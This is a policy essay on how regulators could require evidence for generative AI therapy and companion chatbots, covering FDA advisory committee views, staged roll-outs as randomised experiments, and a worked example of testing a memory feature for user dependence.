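The FDA has not yet decided how much evidence a generative AI therapist would need. At a meeting of its Digital Health Advisory Committee in November 2025, officials said they had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none that used generative AI for mental health. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records how the committee's demands grew as officials changed a hypothetical product.

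The first version was a prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who were not in therapy. The committee wanted trials that compared it with something better than a waiting list, measured patients' functioning as well as their symptoms, and counted missed safety events. Testing would begin under a clinician's supervision and proceed in steps. After release, the manufacturer would watch for changes in the model's performance and for overuse by patients.

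The committee thought a version available without a prescription would be much riskier, especially if it diagnosed people itself. For children and adolescents, members wanted large, dedicated trials and continuous oversight by clinicians. Under this approach, a new group of users or a more independent role for the AI requires new human evidence, even if the underlying model stays the same.

Supervision can make a trial safer but less like ordinary use. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth told the committee about a randomised trial in which his team's chatbot, Therabot, improved symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders. The team monitored every message in near real time and intervened when necessary. A product with a million users could hardly offer the same protection, so its developer would need to study what happens as it reduces supervision.

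In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in all kinds of medical devices and invited comments until 19 October. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says that the paper is not guidance and proposes no change in policy. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices cleared, gives the fullest account of the paper's contents in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

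Under the approach in the paper, manufacturers would first run automated benchmarks on the finished product, not just the model inside it. They would then confirm the results in one or more of five ways, in order of increasing rigour:

1. Test the device on records of real patients.
2. Run it alongside normal care without showing anyone its output.
3. Have trained actors play patients.
4. Have clinicians judge its work on real cases.
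5. Run a prospective study, in some cases a randomised trial.

The riskier the device, the more evidence it would need, and not every device would need a prospective study.

A regulator would learn little about dependence from several of these methods. People can't become attached to a chatbot through replies they never see, and an actor can't report a real attachment. None of the ten benchmark topics that Innolitics lists covers dependence, although the advisory committee had raised it as a risk.

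FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this. It argues that a study before release captures only one version of a product and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring finds failures that nobody could have predicted. Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen took the opposite view at the 2025 meeting. According to FDA's summary, he warned that the agency too often approves products first and evaluates problems later.

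Monitoring is good at finding failures that are visible in a conversation, such as a missed suicide threat, but it is a poor substitute for a study when the harm is gradual and has many other possible causes. Replacing a study with monitoring would be much safer if the monitoring included a comparison group.

### Where the comparison with devices fails

The FDA regulates a device according to its intended use, and manufacturers test it with its intended users. A general chatbot has no single intended use or group of users. One person may use it to write code, another to talk about a divorce, and another for both.

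FDA's oversight of an app depends heavily on the app's purpose, as an FDA (2025) presentation shows. An app that sends daily motivational tips is not a medical device. If an app teaches a daily coping skill to people diagnosed with anxiety, FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules. FDA does oversee apps that provide behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders alongside a clinician's care. A general chatbot can do all three of these things in one conversation.

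Companies can also avoid regulation by how they describe a product's purpose. Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) argues that people regularly use language models as mental health tools, whatever the developers call them. According to the comment, many developers describe their products as wellness or companionship tools to avoid classification as medical devices.

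A regulator could address part of this problem by defining a product's purposes by how people actually use it. If company records showed that many people used a general chatbot for emotional support, the developer would have to test that use, however it marketed the product. The developer would also have to test rare but dangerous uses. The regulator still couldn't make a single judgment of benefits against risks for the whole product, as FDA does for a treatment, because a benefit to programmers does not compensate a lonely user for harm.

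The methods for handling change transfer better. A developer can define a reference version, list the changes it may make, set limits in advance and test the finished product. Small usability tests are also useful for any task with a clear right answer. This approach suits a companion app better than a general chatbot because the app's purpose is narrower.

The biggest difference is legal. A device manufacturer accepts a change control plan to avoid repeated applications to the FDA. Most chatbot developers don't need permission to release an update, so they have no applications to avoid. A regulator would have to make the plan compulsory or offer something in return, such as fewer separate reports.

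Many chatbot products also run on another company's model, which that company can change without the product developer's agreement. FDA has asked how device makers should handle such changes. It is also considering a voluntary confidential file in which model developers would describe their models, though Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that device makers would still have to show that their own products are safe and effective. Companion app developers would similarly need notice of model updates, and preferably the option to keep the old version during a study.

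### Using a phased roll-out as an experiment

Companies often release a new version to some users before others. If the company picks the first users at random, the people still waiting form a control group. The company can then compare the two groups over the same dates, so that a holiday or news event affects both.

These comparisons can detect small changes. Suppose a company with a million users gives an update to a random 100,000. If 5% of users normally spend more than two hours a day with the chatbot, the company could reliably detect a rise to about 5.2%. A trial with 432 people per group could reliably detect only a rise to 10% or more.

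If the company wants everyone to have the update soon, it can switch randomly chosen groups one at a time, in a stepped-wedge design. With four groups and one switch a week, the comparison ends three weeks after the first group switches, when the last group gets the update. To study effects that take months to appear, the company would have to keep a small group on the old version for longer.

Non-random roll-outs can also be informative, but they need more care. Paskov and colleagues suggest that releases by region or type of user may come close to a natural experiment if practical constraints determine the order. Releasing by subscription level is a doubtful example, because people who pay for a companion app are probably more attached to it already. A comparison between countries would need evidence that use followed similar trends in each before the release.

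Researchers also need to survey users to learn whether they feel dependent, which raises the issue of consent. Most users who accept an app's terms have not knowingly agreed to an experiment on their emotional health. The company could invite adults to join a research panel, explain that they may receive some features at different times from others, and randomise only those who agree. People who join may differ from other users, but the comparison within the panel is still fair.

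Some updates should not be part of an experiment. If the company has good evidence that a new version responds better to suicidal users, it should give that version to everyone, and it should not release a version when it has good evidence of harm.

### A companion chatbot with monthly updates

Suppose a companion app for adults has a million users and releases an update on the first of every month. The company screens each version for behaviour that seeks a relationship, such as claiming to miss the user or discouraging them from leaving. It compares the results with those of a fixed reference version that it has already studied with people. It runs a new human study if any of the following happens:

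- The share of simulated conversations with such behaviour is more than 5 percentage points higher than for the reference version.
- An update changes the app's memory, voice, personality or notifications, whatever the test scores.
- The company offers the app to a new group, such as speakers of another language.
- Monitoring finds a lasting rise in signs of dependence or in complaints.
- A year has passed since the last human study.

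China's rules on emotional AI services use some similar triggers for their security assessments.

In March, the company prepares an update that gives the app a much longer memory, which sets off the second trigger. The company releases the rest of the update as usual but leaves the new memory switched off. It then recruits existing users and randomly assigns half of them to have the memory switched on for four weeks. The main measure is a validated questionnaire that gives each person an average dependence score from 1 to 5. Participants also report how often they see friends and family.

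Before the study, the company and the regulator agree that an increase of 0.2 points in the dependence score would be too much. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, the study needs about 336 people per group to give a feature with no effect on dependence a 90% chance of passing. The company would recruit about 500 people per group if it expected a third to drop out, or 840 if it expected to lose three in five, as the ChatGPT trial did.

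The decision depends on the 95% interval for the difference between the groups, not only on the average. With 336 people in each group, these would be three possible results:

| Difference in dependence score | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.07 to 0.17 | Begin a limited release |
| 0.15 | 0.03 to 0.27 | Leave the feature off and revise it or study more people |
| 0.35 | 0.23 to 0.47 | Reject the feature |

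As in equivalence testing, an uncertain result does not count as a pass. A feature that truly raised scores by 0.1 points, half the limit, would pass only about 37% of the time. The company could improve its chances by recruiting more people, whereas under a rule that required proof of harm, it would benefit from running a small study.

If the feature passes, the company gives it to a random 10% of users for a month and compares their use and complaints with everyone else's. It releases the feature to all users if no new problem appears.

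Small increases could still add up. If six features in a row each passed testing but raised dependence by 0.1 points, the total increase might be 0.6 points. The annual study should therefore randomly assign new users to either the latest version or the fixed reference version. New users would not lose a companion they already know, but the results would be less informative about people who have used the app for years.

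At the start of each year, the regulator would receive the plan, including the triggers, the questionnaire and the 0.2-point limit. Each month it would get a list of changes and the screening results. For a human study, it would receive the protocol before recruitment began, and later each group's results, the number who dropped out, any harm to participants, and anonymised data. If a feature failed, the regulator would hear within days.

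No regulator currently requires this package. Checking it would be less work for regulators than running the tests. According to FDA's summary, Jacobson thinks developers of AI therapy should continuously evaluate their own systems while the agency audits the process. Regulators would still need to rerun some tests, since an audit based entirely on a company's own data could miss what the company left out.

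### When the result comes after the next update

Recruitment might take two weeks, the study four and the analysis two. If recruitment began on 1 March, the analysis would finish around 26 April, after the April update and just before the May one. The participants would have used the March version throughout, but the company would want to add the memory feature to the May version.

If the April and May updates set off no triggers and their screening results were close to March's, the company could reasonably apply the March result. It could not do so if the April update had given the companion a warmer personality, because a long memory might have little effect in a reserved companion but a large effect in one that often says it misses the user. The company would need to test memory and personality together.

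A company that triggered new studies every month would always have some in progress and would struggle to tell which result applied to which version. It could avoid this by limiting changes in the model's relationship with users to two releases a year, while still fixing errors and improving factual answers every month.

The delay would do more harm if the company had switched the memory on for everyone in March. By the time a bad result arrived, a million people would have used it for nearly two months. Removing the feature could also distress those who had become attached to a companion that remembered them. In the staged version, only the roughly 500 people in one study group would have used it.

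A result about an outdated version can still improve later screening. If people became more dependent on versions that scored higher in simulation, the company would have better grounds for its trigger. If they became dependent on a version with an ordinary score, the company would need a new test.

### Who could pay

The simplest arrangement is for developers to pay for studies of their own products, as device manufacturers usually do. Paying gives them a reason to avoid unnecessary risky changes, but it lets them choose the researchers. A regulator could instead collect a fee and have an independent body commission the work. For example, a fee of 25 cents per user per year would raise $250,000 from an app with a million users and $5,000 from one with 20,000. Pooling the money would allow studies of small apps whose developers could not afford their own.

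Several companies could also share a panel of volunteers, along with the staff who recruit them, collect their answers and help anyone in distress. This would make each study faster and cheaper. But members would become practised at answering the questions, and after several studies they might no longer resemble ordinary users. The panel would regularly need new members to replace them, and it could not supply people who had never used a companion app.

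Public institutes are better placed to pay for work that benefits everyone, such as validating questionnaires or testing whether simulation scores predict harm. Paskov and colleagues argue that public and philanthropic funders can support evaluations that no single organisation has an incentive to undertake. Long studies of dependence are an example, since one company would pay for the whole study and its competitors could use the findings.

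Funders can also release money in stages. Patricia Areán, a former division director at the US National Institute of Mental Health, recommended to FDA's committee that funding be phased so that tools that prove safe can expand more quickly. A public institute could pay for a pilot with 50 people, then fund the full study only if participants stayed in the pilot and the questionnaire worked. It should not require the pilot to find harm, because 50 people are too few to detect it.
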